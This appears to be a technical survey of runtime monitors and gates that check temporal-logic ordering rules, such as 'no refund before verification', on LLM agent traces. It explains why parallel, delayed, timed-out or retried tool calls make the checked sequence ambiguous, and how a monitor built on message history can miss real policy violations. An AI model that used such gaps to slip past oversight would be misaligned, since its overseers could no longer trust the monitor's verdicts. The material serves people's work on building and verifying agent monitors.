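# Checking temporal rules on AI agents whose tool calls run in parallel, arrive late or are retried

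## Temporal rules and the single sequence they are checked on

Temporal rules for AI agents, such as "no refund before an identity check", restrict the order in which an agent acts. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic. A program called a monitor then reads the events of a run and computes a verdict on each rule: satisfied, violated or undecided.

Here, an agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are external functions such as a database query or a payment. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool with particular arguments. The model only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, finds the request in that text, sends it to the right service and adds the answer to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it writes again. This repeats until the model writes a reply to the user instead of a request. The monitor works on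 a trace, which is the finite sequence of events the harness recorded.

The order of calls needs its own rules because checking each call separately misses ordering errors. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built four short traces that each break a rule, although every call in them also occurs in some compliant trace. One has a refund without the policy check that should precede it, and another has too many transfers. Their temporal monitor caught all four, but a guard that judges one call at a time can't catch any of them.

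Temporal rules can be checked only on a sequence, so someone has to choose one. The choice hardly matters if an agent makes one call, waits for the answer and then makes the next. It matters more now that agents issue several calls in one turn, get some answers late and repeat calls that failed.

### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) for infinite traces in 1977, and De Giacomo and Vardi gave the version for finite traces, LTLf, in 2013. Agent runs end, so LTLf suits them. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) defines a trace as a sequence π₀ π₁ … πₙ₋₁ in which each position is the set of atoms (elementary statements) that are true at that point. If the agent calls the refund tool at position 3, then π₃ contains the atom `refund`. The definition allows a position to contain two calls or none, so having one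 call per position is a modelling choice.

Formulas consist of atoms, the connectives "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" (¬, ∧, ∨, →), and the temporal operators below. A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at position 0.

| Operator | Holds at position i when | Tool-call example |
|---|---|---|
| next, X φ | position i+1 exists and φ holds there | `refund → X notify`: the call right after this refund is a notification |
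| weak next, X_w φ | i is the last position, or φ holds at i+1 | `refund → X_w notify`: the same, but the run may stop at the refund |
| always, G φ | φ holds at i and at every later position | `G ¬delete_account`: the agent never deletes an account |
| eventually, F φ | φ holds at i or at some later position | `F close_ticket`: the agent closes the ticket at some point |
| until, φ U ψ | ψ holds at some j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j | `(¬refund) U verify`: a verification comes, and no refund precedes it |
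| weak until, φ W ψ | φ U ψ holds, or φ holds from i to the end | `(¬refund) W verify`: no refund precedes the first verification, which may never come |

X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F φ abbreviates true U φ, G φ abbreviates ¬F ¬φ, weak next is ¬X ¬φ, and weak until is (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

The weak forms exist because finite traces end. The last position has no next one, and *LeanLTL* (2025), which formalises several of these logics in a proof assistant, makes strong next false there and weak next true. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (2021) takes weak until as the basic operator instead of until. Weak until matters more for agents than weak next. An agent that answers a question about opening hours and issues no refund has not broken a refund policy, yet `(¬refund) U verify` is false on its trace because no verification ever happens.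 `(¬refund) W verify` is true on that trace because it doesn't require a verification when there is no refund.

Neither form of until requires the left-hand formula to hold at position j itself, so if a single position contained both `verify` and `refund`, `(¬refund) W verify` would still hold. This cannot happen with one call per position, but when a turn contains two calls, it depends on whether the trace puts both at the same position.

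These operators constrain the occurrence and order of observations but not the time elapsed between them (*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, 2026). In plain LTLf, a notification one second after a refund counts the same as one a week after it, and timestamps matter only for sorting the events. Metric temporal logic adds explicit time bounds.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

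Every formula is either true or false on a complete trace. A monitor that watches a live run has only a prefix, so it needs a third verdict, "undecided". Suppose the rule is `F close_ticket` and the agent has made three calls, none of which closes the ticket. The formula is false on those three positions, but the verdict should be "undecided" because the fourth call may close the ticket. The verdict on `G ¬delete_account` should also be "undecided" if no call has deleted the account so far, because a later call may delete it.

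Xiao and colleagues use a finer, four-valued scheme from the runtime-verification literature. A prefix permanently satisfies a formula if every finite extension of the prefix satisfies it, and permanently violates it if every extension violates it. Otherwise the formula is currently satisfied or currently violated, according to its value on the prefix alone. "Undecided" covers both currently satisfied and currently violated. The difference between these two matters once the run ends, because the current value then becomes the final one.

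A bad prefix is one that violates a rule permanently, whatever calls follow. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) call a rule enforceable if it has a bad prefix. `G ¬delete_account` is enforceable because any prefix containing a deletion violates it permanently. `F close_ticket` is not, because a later call could always close the ticket, so their system defers such rules to the end of the run. At that point, Xiao and colleagues' system also lists every pending obligation and prompts the agent to fulfill it. Any rule still unmet after that counts as violated.

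*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same test, framed as satisfiability. Its system, Agent-C, translates the rule and the trace so far into first-order logic, and counts the trace as compliant if a solver finds that some continuation could satisfy the rule. When the model tries to stop, Agent-C appends a special end event and runs the solver again, which settles the rules that still require something to happen.

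Bad prefixes make it possible to turn a monitor into a gate, which can also refuse a proposed call before it runs. The system of Xiao and colleagues keeps a remainder of each formula, rewrites it after every event and reports a permanent violation when the remainder simplifies to false. These reports are always correct, but they can come later than the first bad prefix.

### What gets a position

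All of this assumes a position 0, a position 1 and so on. AgentLTL, Agent-C and ContrAgent (the system of Xiao and colleagues) each set those positions by definition, in slightly different ways.

In AgentLTL, a call is a record of the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the call's position. Elkoussy and Perez state that the position induces a total order, with call i before call j exactly when i < j. Ordering predicates therefore compare integers. `Before(verify, refund)` is true when the first verification has a lower position than the first refund, and false if either is missing.

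Most ordering rules have to use predicates like this one, because AgentLTL evaluates its built-in atoms over the whole trace. `Called(verify)` is true at position 0 if a verification occurs anywhere in the trace. The formula `(¬Called(refund)) W Called(verify)` therefore holds on any trace that contains a verification, even if the verification comes after the refund. To require verification before any refund, one would write that either no refund occurs or `Before(verify, refund)` holds, or define a custom predicate, which receives the current position.

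Elkoussy and Perez score compliance without using a language model as judge. Each rule has a weight, and a trace's compliance is one minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. The score can be used to grade finished runs and as a training reward, and the enforceable rules can gate calls. In tests on seven models, a gate that blocked a violating call with a warning, but let an identical repeat through, raised mean compliance for five of them. They also fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model, with the score as half of its reward. On two procedures absent from training, its accuracy rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and its compliance from 0.628 to 0.803.

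The models did worst on order. Without a gate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed 15% of the checks on the global sequence of calls. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that many such failures come from shortcuts such as "batching sequential calls into parallel steps". If so, the models lost some of their score for running calls in parallel, and comparing the calls' positions in the sequence cannot show whether that parallelism was harmful. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge a related limitation, that their logic cannot express non-interference between parallel tool calls.

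ContrAgent keeps an event history and an action trace. The event history contains everything that crosses the interface, including calls, returns and inputs to the model. A fixed function maps this history to the action trace, and the rules apply only to the action trace. Each agent action has one position in the trace. A return adds information to the entry for the call it answers but doesn't get a position, so the temporal operator X refers to the next agent action.

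This convention is sensible for people who write rules. ContrAgent supports rules of the form `G(trigger → X tool)`, which require the agent to call a certain tool immediately after a trigger. If returns took up positions, the position after a call would normally hold that call's own return, and the rule would fail even if the agent's next call was the required one. The convention also lets Xiao and colleagues compile each rule once and use it both as a gate and for replaying recorded traces. On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, the gate raised the share of forbidden tasks that the system blocked from 32% to 98%, while success on permitted tasks was 91% without the gate and 90% with it.

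A drawback of this convention is that different runs can have the same action trace. In one run, the agent issues a verification, gets "ok" and then issues a refund. In another, it issues both at once and the "ok" arrives afterwards. Once all the returns are in, both runs have the action trace verification then refund, provided that the harness lists the verification first. The event history still shows the difference, but X, U and the other operators do not range over it.

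Agent-C's trace is a list, formally a map from natural numbers to events. Each event records the tool, its input, some facts about the state of the tools just before the call, and the output. Kamath and colleagues define their ordering predicates directly on the numbers. `Before` holds if for every refund at time t there is a verification at some t′ < t, and `After` is the same with t′ > t.

Here execution is sequential, as well as the record of it. The model of execution has one slot for a pending call and one for its output, and the step that queries the language model applies only when both are empty. Two calls can therefore never be open at once, and the order of calls in the list is also the order of execution. This allows a proof that if the trace so far complies and the procedure returns a new tool call, the trace with that call appended also complies. On τ-bench, a benchmark of retail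 and airline service tasks, conformance to policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, and both models completed slightly more tasks than before.

Kamath and colleagues assume in their proof that no other process modifies the tools' state, and in their semantics that state changes only in the step that executes a call. The proof therefore does not cover a payment service that completes a request long after the caller gave up on it.

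*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes Oroboro, a Python package that also uses a single sequence. The user chooses an event, and time moves forward one step whenever it occurs. In a test on a system of three agents, that event was the hook that fires just before a tool call, so "next" meant the next call issued, regardless of which results had come back.

### The refund run

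A short example, the refund run, shows how these conventions differ. A customer asks for a refund on one order, and the agent has three tools: `verify` checks the customer's identity, `refund` pays the money back and `notify` sends the customer a message.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent issues verify(customer) and refund(order) in one turn |
| 2 s | verify returns "ok" |
| 5 s | refund times out: the harness stops waiting for an answer |
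| 6 s | The agent issues refund(order) again, together with notify(customer) |
| 7 s | Both calls return |
| 90 s | The first refund takes effect after all |

The company has three rules.

**The verification rule:** no refund until a verification.

`(¬refund) W verify`

This rule has almost the same wording as one Xiao and colleagues use, "refund only after a policy check", for which they write out the weak until in full. The first verification or refund permanently settles whether the rule is satisfied or violated.

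**The single-refund rule:** at most one refund per order.

`G(refund → X_w G ¬refund)`

The rule is that after one refund there is never another. Its formula needs a weak next operator, because otherwise a refund as the last call of a run would count as a violation. The refund run involves only one customer order; if there were several, each would need its own copy of the formula. A prefix containing a second refund is a bad prefix, but no prefix can permanently satisfy the rule, since another refund is always possible until the run ends. ContrAgent and AgentLTL can also express the rule with a counter, by limiting the number of refund calls to one.

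**The notification rule:** every refund is eventually followed by a notification.

`G(refund → F notify)`

This rule has no bad prefix, so it stays undecided throughout the run. One notification is enough for any number of earlier refunds.

The formulas for the three rules are precise, but the sequence to check them on is still undecided. In the order the agent issued them, the calls are verify, refund, refund, notify, if the order of two calls within one turn means anything. In order of return, the verification comes first, the first refund has only a timeout, and the second refund and the notification are tied at 7 s. In order of effect, the first refund comes last, 83 seconds after the notification call returned. The atoms are ambiguous too: `verify` could mark the request or the "ok", and `refund` could mark a request for money or the payment itself.

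## How the order of tool calls is lost between the model and the world

The refund run has no single sequence because a tool call is not a single event. A call has four moments:

- issue, when the harness sends the call to the tool
- effect, when the tool changes or reads the world
- return, when the tool's answer reaches the harness
- delivery, when the harness puts that answer into the model's context

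Within one call these moments mostly come in that order, except that the effect can come after the return. This happens when a service accepts a job, answers "accepted" and does the work later. A call that times out has no return, so the harness writes an error message and delivers that instead.

Across calls, each moment has its own order. In the refund run they come out like this:

| Call | Issue | Effect | Return | Delivery |
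|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 0 s | by 2 s | 2 s | between 5 s and 6 s |
| first refund | 0 s | 90 s | none | between 5 s and 6 s, as a timeout error |
| second refund | 6 s | between 6 s and 7 s | 7 s | after 7 s |
| notify | 6 s | between 6 s and 7 s | 7 s | after 7 s |

The harness in this example waits until every call in a turn has returned or timed out, then delivers all the results together. The identity service answered at 2 s, but the harness held its "ok" for at least three more seconds because the refund was still pending.

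The order of effects is only partly known, because the second refund and the notification both took effect between 6 s and 7 s, and either could have happened first.

Whether the run followed the verification rule depends on which column one reads. The identity check was over by 2 s and no money moved before 6 s, so the effects came in the right order. But the agent requested the first refund before its context contained the "ok". The run was therefore fine if the company's aim is to keep money from unverified customers, but not if the agent is supposed to wait for the answer before it acts.

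### What the interfaces promise

Model vendors could settle part of this by promising that calls run in the order the model lists them, but they promise much less in their documentation.

OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises developers to assume that a response contains several calls, each with an identifier. The developer's code runs the calls and returns each output with the matching identifier. OpenAI does not specify the order in which the code should run calls from one turn, or the order of the outputs in the next request. The sample code runs the calls one at a time, but a developer could run them concurrently without breaking any written rule. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) complain in *Concurrency without Model Changes* that parallel-calling interfaces in general leave execution order ambiguous.

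OpenAI does give one piece of advice that bears on order, which is to merge functions that the model always calls in sequence. If the refund tool runs the identity check itself, the model can no longer put those two steps in the wrong order.

Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* states that the API "doesn't prescribe an execution order", so developers can run the calls concurrently, sequentially as listed, or in any combination. Anthropic advises that independent, read-only calls are usually safe to run in parallel, but that tools with side effects, shared state or ordering requirements might be better run one after another. The exceptions are its computer-use and browser-use tools, for which the harness has to run a turn's calls in the listed order and stop at the first failure.

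An earlier version of Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, with sample code for Claude Opus 4.8, described the calls in one turn as "unordered" and added that Claude issues dependent calls in separate turns. Under that wording, a trace that puts `verify` before `refund` because the model listed it first contains an order that the model never expressed. Under the current wording, the calls may or may not have run in the listed order, and the reader of a trace has to know the harness to tell.

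Both versions include the same fallback for dependent calls that are issued in one turn. The harness runs them, and if one fails because its prerequisite isn't there yet, the harness returns the error and Claude issues that call again. This works for a call that reads a file before another call has created it, but not for the refund, because a payment service will pay an unverified customer unless someone has programmed it to check for verification.

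Google's interface also supports several calls at once. Google Cloud's code sample *Parallel function calling* executes them in parallel and returns their results to the model. The order of effects can matter here too, since Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* lists creating invoices and sending emails among the actions models can take.

Developers can turn parallel calls off. In OpenAI's API, setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to zero or one call per turn. Anthropic's equivalent, `disable_parallel_tool_use`, allows at most one call under the default settings. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, developers have to set it on the request that returns the calls. If they set it later, the API appears to ignore it. Anthropic also suggests adding a line to the system prompt that tells Claude to batch only independent calls. This makes dependent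 batches rarer but doesn't rule them out, because Claude may not always follow the instruction.

With one call per turn and a harness that waits for every answer, the orders of issue, return and delivery are the same. The order of effects usually matches too, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, the first refund in the refund run would still time out and pay out late, whichever way the developer set the switch. Making one call per turn also adds latency, because independent lookups have to wait for each other.

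### The order in which results go back

The order in which results are delivered is largely a matter of formatting. Anthropic requires one result for each call, all in the next user message, and matches results to calls by their identifiers. The results must come before any text in that message, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows that putting text first causes an error. If the harness decides not to run a call, it must still return a result, marked as an error with a short explanation. If developers spread the results over several messages, Claude makes fewer parallel calls afterwards.

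The closest thing to an answer for OpenAI's API is a reply on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Should parallel function calling results be returned in the same order*. According to the reply, outputs can be returned out of order as long as they are in the same request. The person who asked believed that Gemini requires the original order. Neither remark is an official statement.

A result's position in the model's context is weak evidence of when the tool answered, because many harnesses collect results as they arrive and then sort them into the order of the calls.

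Some interfaces let the model continue before tool results arrive. In 2025, Google's Live API for spoken conversation offered a non-blocking mode, in which the model kept talking while the function ran. The developer chose whether the result interrupted the model, waited until it was idle or entered the context silently. The time of delivery therefore depended on the conversation as well as the tool.

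The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting harnesses to tool servers, added something similar in its November 2025 version, as an experimental feature called tasks. A server can answer a request immediately with a task identifier. The client then polls for the task's status and collects the result when it is ready. The immediate answer means only that the server has accepted the job. If it is logged as the call's return, the return will often appear before the effect. If `refund` is defined as "the refund call returned", the monitor will then count money that has not moved.

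### Tool-effect reordering

In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems*, Khan (2026) names and exactly defines one mismatch between the order in which an agent issues tool calls and the order in which they take effect. This single-author preprint mostly concerns machine-checked proofs about agents that share memory.

Khan models a run as a history h, which is a sequence of operation records. In one operation, an agent reads shared state, spends some seconds generating text and then writes. For this anomaly, each record also has two sequences of writes, where a write is a pair of a memory cell and a value. The issuance order, io, is the order in which the agent intended to issue the writes. The commit order, co, is the order in which the runtime actually externalizes them. The history exhibits tool-effect reordering when there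 is a record i such that

|h[i].io| ≥ 2, h[i].co ≠ h[i].io, and h[i].co is a permutation of h[i].io.

So the operation has at least two writes, and they take effect in a different order from the one they were issued in. A model checker, which searches the possible states of a small system, found a minimal example in which one agent issues a write to cell c₁ and then one to c₂, but the runtime commits c₂ first.

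The definition uses writes because one call can have several effects that happen at different times. In Khan's example, one tool sends an email and then updates a shared cell. A second tool updates its cell and then sends its email. The emails can go out in the intended order while the cells change in the opposite order.

The definition requires co to be a permutation of io, so it excludes writes that go missing or happen twice, which are a different kind of fault. It compares order only within one record, so it also misses an effect that is delayed past a later turn. It counts every swap as tool-effect reordering, even a harmless one such as two emails to unrelated customers going out in reverse order.

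The refund run shows how much this leaves out. If each turn is one operation, the first turn can't be reordered, however late the payment comes, because it contains only one write (`verify` only reads). The second turn contains a refund and a notification, which may or may not have swapped. The late payment counts as a reordering only if the whole run is one operation. The issuance order is then refund, refund, notify, assuming the model listed the second refund before the notification, but the first refund's payment comes after the notification in the commit order.

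### The LangGraph case

Khan also reproduced the anomaly in LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. Its ToolNode component runs the calls that a model makes in one turn by passing them to `asyncio.gather`, a Python function that runs several jobs concurrently and returns their results in the order of its inputs. The results therefore come back in the order the model listed the calls, but the calls' effects can happen in a different order.

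The test used ToolNode from LangGraph version 1.2.5 and a task with five tools that only make sense in sequence: create a database, run migrations, load reference data, build a search index and enable live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but gave no instruction to work in parallel. The executor and the models' calls were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and used timed pauses for their latencies.

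| Model | Turns with several calls | Turns with effects out of order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 60, over two prompts | 0 |

GPT-4o mini listed the calls in the correct order, but differences in latency reordered their effects. In every trace, the effects came in order of latency, fastest first, and no reordering occurred when Khan gave all the tools the same latency. The reordering led the harness to enable simulated live traffic to a database that did not exist yet.

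Tool calls took effect out of order more often in longer batches. With GPT-4o mini, this happened in 4 of the 12 turns with two calls and in all 18 turns with five. This is roughly what we would expect if the latencies fall in random order, because two calls would then swap half the time and five would keep their order once in 120.

In all 33 turns with several calls, the message history listed the results in the order of the calls, although the effects happened out of order in 24 of those turns. A monitor that took its trace from that list would always have recorded the database as created before the traffic started.

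The rates mean little outside this set-up because they depend on the latencies Khan chose and on three models that were small or old by June 2026. Khan presents the result as proof that the defect exists and an explanation of how it works, not as an estimate of how common it is. The simulation also makes the problem look harder to notice than it would be with these tools, since a real migration on a missing database would fail and the error would appear in the message history. The dangerous cases are pairs like `refund` and `notify`, where both calls succeed in either order and the customer may read "your refund has been paid" before it has been.

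The mechanism is the more robust part of the finding, since it follows from how `asyncio.gather` works. Khan found no ToolNode option that preserves the listed order, and a user of LangGraph's JavaScript version had already asked for one. An executor that ran the calls one at a time removed the reordering. ToolNode doesn't violate Anthropic's documentation, which lists concurrent execution as one of several strategies.

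### Results that arrive late

In the LangGraph case, the effects were out of order but the model got all its results before it continued. If results arrive late and the model doesn't have to wait, it may choose its next call without information that the call needs.

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation. Each of its 712 instances gives the model two or three separate tasks at once, drawn from a pool of 358 that were adapted from two existing tool-use benchmarks. Within a task, the calls have a fixed order because later calls depend on earlier ones. The model makes one call per turn and names the task it belongs to. The environment returns a notice that the result isn't ready, then supplies the result a number of turns later. Meanwhile, the model can work on another task. An instance counts as solved only if every task in it has the right calls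 and leaves the environment in the right state.

The best of 19 models in the main experiment, GPT-4.1, solved 38.1% of the instances, and GPT-5 solved 31.3%. These figures don't isolate the effect of delay, since several tasks at once are hard even when results come immediately. But Shi and colleagues also ran four open models with immediate results. Weighted by the number of two-task and three-task instances, their scores compare as follows:

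| Model | Solved with immediate results | Solved with delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 31% |

Delay cost the three weaker models more than half of their successes and the strongest about a fifth.

Longer delays generally hurt performance more. Shi and colleagues tested twelve models with random delays of zero or one turn and of one or two turns, and all twelve did worse with the longer delays. GPT-4.1 fell from 34.6% to 29.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 26.3% to 16.6%. With a fixed delay of two turns, they scored 26.4% and 14.6%. Qwen-Max, however, scored higher with the fixed two-turn delay (30.8%) than in the main experiment (25.6%), so noise or something else besides the delay also affects the scores.

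The benchmark's environment allows results to arrive out of order, but the random-delay tests probably provide little evidence about that. The model makes one call per turn and the delays differ by at most one turn, so a later call's result can arrive in the same turn as an earlier one's but not before it. The drop in these tests is mostly due to results arriving late.

Shi and colleagues stress the error of issuing a task's next call before the result of the previous one has arrived. Weaker models make this error, and sometimes invent arguments based on what they assume the result will be. Stronger models more often recognize that the call depends on that result and work on another task while they wait. Other errors include forgetting a task and using one task's tools on another. Some small models switched between tasks often and still scored badly.

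A rule about the order of calls can't easily catch an agent that makes its next call before the previous result arrives. As with ContrAgent's action traces, the calls are in the right order whether or not a result came back in between. In AsyncTool, the mistake can show up in the second call's arguments, because that call needs a value from the first. But in the refund run, `refund(order)` uses nothing from the result of `verify(customer)`, so its arguments are the same even if the agent didn't wait.

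Most of the models in this benchmark are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better, but the gap in the trace doesn't depend on the model.

### What logs record

Most agent logs start from the message history, because the harness has to keep it anyway. The history records the order in which the model listed its calls and the harness placed the results in the context. It reliably shows what information the model had when it issued each call, which is needed to detect an agent that proceeds before it has the results it needs. It records the effects of calls only as the tools reported them.

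OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording operations across services, represents each operation as a span with a start time, an end time and usually a link to a parent span. (In OpenTelemetry, "trace" means the whole tree of spans, not a sequence of events.) If the harness opens a span when it sends a call and closes it when the answer arrives, the start time records when the call was issued and the end time records when it returned. Two calls from the same turn typically appear as siblings under one parent, and the tree does not order siblings.

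| Record | Issue | Effect | Return | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | order of the listing | no | no | yes, in the order the harness chose |
| Harness span around a call | start time | no | end time | no |
| Span or log entry in the tool's service | no | approximately, on the service's clock | no | no |

Sorting spans by start time gives the order of issue, and sorting by end time gives the order of return. Tracing libraries normally export a span once it has ended, so a program that reads spans as they arrive gets roughly the order of return, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. Neither order is the order of effects. In the refund run, the span for the first refund runs from 0 s to 5 s and ends in a timeout, but the payment happens at 90 s, outside every span the harness recorded.

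If the tool's own service also emits spans, and the harness passes along the identifiers that connect them, the log contains a second interval nearer to the effect. The payment may still commit anywhere inside that interval, or after it if the service puts the job in a queue. A timestamp at the commit itself would be better, but many external services don't provide one.

Even exact timestamps can give the wrong order when they come from different machines. Suppose the payment service stamps the second refund at 6.55 s and the messaging service stamps the customer's notification of it at 6.40 s. Sorting by timestamp puts the notification before the refund. But if the payment service's clock runs 0.3 s ahead of the messaging service's clock, the refund happened at 6.25 s on the messaging clock, before the notification.

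Clock synchronization makes such offsets smaller but doesn't remove them. Timestamps from two machines establish an order only if they differ by more than the greatest possible offset between the clocks, and logs seldom record that bound. Synchronization can also set a clock back, so that a later event on the same machine gets an earlier timestamp. Timestamps are usually safe for ordering calls that are seconds apart, but they are least reliable for calls from the same turn, which often take effect within a fraction of a second of each other.

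This affects the times of issue and return less, because the harness can record both using one clock, but effects happen wherever the tools run. The payment service's ledger can show the order of the two refunds if a single database committed both, but it can't show whether either happened before or after a different company's server sent a notification.

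## Partial orders of calls: causality, overlap and independence

When we don't know which of two effects came first, we can leave the pair unordered instead of guessing. A partial order is a relation that orders some pairs of events and can leave others unordered. It is transitive, and no event precedes itself. A serialization is a sequence of all the events that preserves the order of every ordered pair, so a run with unordered pairs has more than one serialization.

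Tool calls have two natural partial orders. In the causal order, one event precedes another if it could have influenced it. In the real-time order, one call precedes another if it returned before the harness issued the other. Two calls are independent if it makes no difference which goes first. Independence is easy to confuse with both orders, but it isn't an order, and calls can be unordered without being independent.

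### Causal order

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined causal order for processes that exchange messages. A process is any set of events that already has a total order. The happened-before relation, written →, is the smallest relation that meets three conditions:

1. If a and b belong to the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
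3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport informally reads a → b to mean that a could have affected b, whether or not it did.

To apply this to an agent, we have to decide what the processes are. Suppose we treat the whole harness as one process. Everything it records then forms a single sequence, and a verification that returned at 2 s precedes a refund sent at 3 s, even if the model wrote both requests before it saw either answer. If we want the order to reflect what the model could know, it's better to treat the model as one process, whose events are issues and deliveries, and the handling of each call outside the model as a separate process. Lamport's conditions then give the following:

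- The issue of a call precedes its effect.
- The effect precedes the return, and the return precedes the delivery, provided that the tool answers only after it has acted.
- The delivery of a result precedes every later issue by the same model.

The effect of one call therefore precedes the effect of another if the harness delivered the first call's result before issuing the second call. In the refund run, the verification precedes both the second refund and the notification. This holds even if the model ignored the "ok", because the "ok" was in its context and could have influenced what it wrote next.

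The effects of two calls from the same turn are unordered. The harness may send one request slightly earlier, but that only determines the order in which the calls are issued.

When a call times out, the timeout doesn't establish that the call's effect came before the effects of calls issued afterwards. The harness's error message causally follows the issuing of the call, but not its effect. The same is true when a tool replies "accepted" before doing the work.

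A call can depend causally on an earlier call's result even if the model hadn't seen that result when it wrote the request. Feng and colleagues built AsyncFC, a layer between model and tools that answers each call immediately with a placeholder for the result. The model can pass that placeholder as an argument to another call. AsyncFC delays the second call until the value exists, so the first call's effect precedes the second's.

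Other links bypass the harness too. Lamport's example is a person who sends a request from one computer and then phones a friend, who sends another request from a second computer. The system can't determine that the first request came first, because the phone call was not one of its messages. Tools can have such channels as well. If the payment service reports each payment to the messaging service, which waits for that report before it writes to the customer, the refund precedes the notification, but the harness's record doesn't show this. A partial order built from that record may therefore lack some ordered pairs and allow serializations that could never have occurred.

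### Logical clocks and vector clocks

Lamport also showed how to number events so that the numbers agree with causality. Each process keeps a counter and increases it between events. Every message carries the sender's count, and the receiver moves its own counter past that number. If a → b, then a gets the lower number. A lower number doesn't imply that a → b, because concurrent events may also get different numbers. Sorting by these numbers, with a fixed rule for ties, gives one serialization, but other numberings that meet the same condition can give others, so the run itself determines only the partial order.

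Vector clocks remove the ambiguity by having each process keep a count for every process, not just for itself, and send the whole list with each message. An event's entry for process B is the number of B's events in its causal past, including the event itself if it belongs to B. One event happened before another exactly when none of its entries is larger than the other's and at least one is smaller. Bollig (2026) uses vector clocks for multi-agent systems in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*.

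These are the values for the refund run. The model's three events are issuing the first turn, receiving that turn's results and issuing the second turn. Each call has one event outside the model, its effect. The vector's entries are for the model, the verification, the first refund, the second refund and the notification.

| Effect | Lamport's number | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| verify | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
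| first refund | 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| second refund | 5 | (3, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| notify | 5 | (3, 1, 0, 0, 1) |

Lamport's numbers put the first refund before the second, although the money moved in the opposite order. The vectors leave the first refund unordered with the other three, because its third entry is 1 where theirs is 0, and each of theirs is larger in some other entry. The verification's vector is no larger than the second refund's in any entry, so the verification came before the second refund.

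The harness can compute the vector timestamps itself, because it knows which results it delivered before it issued each call. This makes the method usable with outside services such as a payment company, which won't attach vector timestamps to its replies.

### Real-time order

*Linearizability*, Herlihy and Wing's 1990 paper on objects shared by several processes, uses a different order. It describes a run as a history H, a sequence of invocations and responses, which for tool calls are issues and returns. Operation e precedes operation f, written e <_H f, if the response to e comes before the invocation of f. Operations that overlap in time are unordered.

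If the harness delivered one call's result before issuing another call, the first call had already returned when the second was issued. So among answered calls from one model, causal order implies real-time order. Real-time order does not imply causal order, even with a single agent. Suppose the model requests `verify` and `refund` in one turn and the harness runs them one at a time, `verify` first. The verification returns before the harness sends the refund, so it is earlier in real time, but the model requested the refund without knowing the verification's result.

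Real-time order and causal order differ more often when there are several agents. Khan gives an example in which a flight-booking agent reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the reservation. During that time, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June. The change of date precedes the booking in real time, but it isn't in the booking's causal past. In Bollig's example, an agent that merges code has received a report that the tests passed, but a later test has failed and the message about it hasn't arrived yet.

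Khan treats the booking as an anomaly, while Bollig's system lets the merge go ahead. Bollig's system decides by what information could have reached the merging agent, and sorting the log by sending time would wrongly suggest that the agent had received news of the failure. Khan checks whether the result fits the current state of the world, and the traveller has the wrong ticket whatever information the agent had. The two readings of the verification rule differ in the same way. Waiting for the "ok" depends on causal order, while keeping money from unverified customers depends on the order of effects in real time.

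Vector clocks can't answer questions about real-time order. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) examines protocols that must report real-time order, and notes that vector clocks reconstruct happened-before exactly but that this is the wrong relation for the task. A single harness can get the real-time order of calls by using one clock to record when each call is issued and when it returns. Harnesses on different machines have the clock problems described earlier.

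### Where the effect falls within a call

Overlapping calls still have effects, and linearizability is a way to reason about when these happened. Herlihy and Wing call a history linearizable if each operation appears to take effect at a single instant between its invocation and its response. More exactly, it must be possible to add responses to some of the unanswered invocations, drop the other unanswered ones, and find a sequential history S such that:

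- S contains the same operations with the same answers, keeps each process's own order, and is correct behaviour for the object when operations run one at a time.
- S keeps every order in <_H.

In their model, each process makes one call at a time, so calls from the same turn must be treated as coming from different processes.

Their running example is a queue, from which items should leave in the order they entered. Suppose one process starts adding x, and another removes x before the call to add it has returned. This is linearizable, because the addition can take effect before it returns. But if the addition of x returns before the addition of y begins, and the first removal gives y, then no choice of instants at which the calls took effect can explain the result, so the queue is faulty.

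The requirement about answers is useful for agents because an answer can show which overlapping call took effect first. If two refund calls for the same order overlap and the second returns "already refunded", the first must have taken effect before the second. The answers in the refund run don't contain enough information to show this.

Linearizability is also local, meaning that a history is linearizable exactly when its calls to each object form a linearizable history. So if the identity, payment and messaging services are each linearizable, a single ordering of all the calls is consistent with all their responses, even though the services never coordinate.

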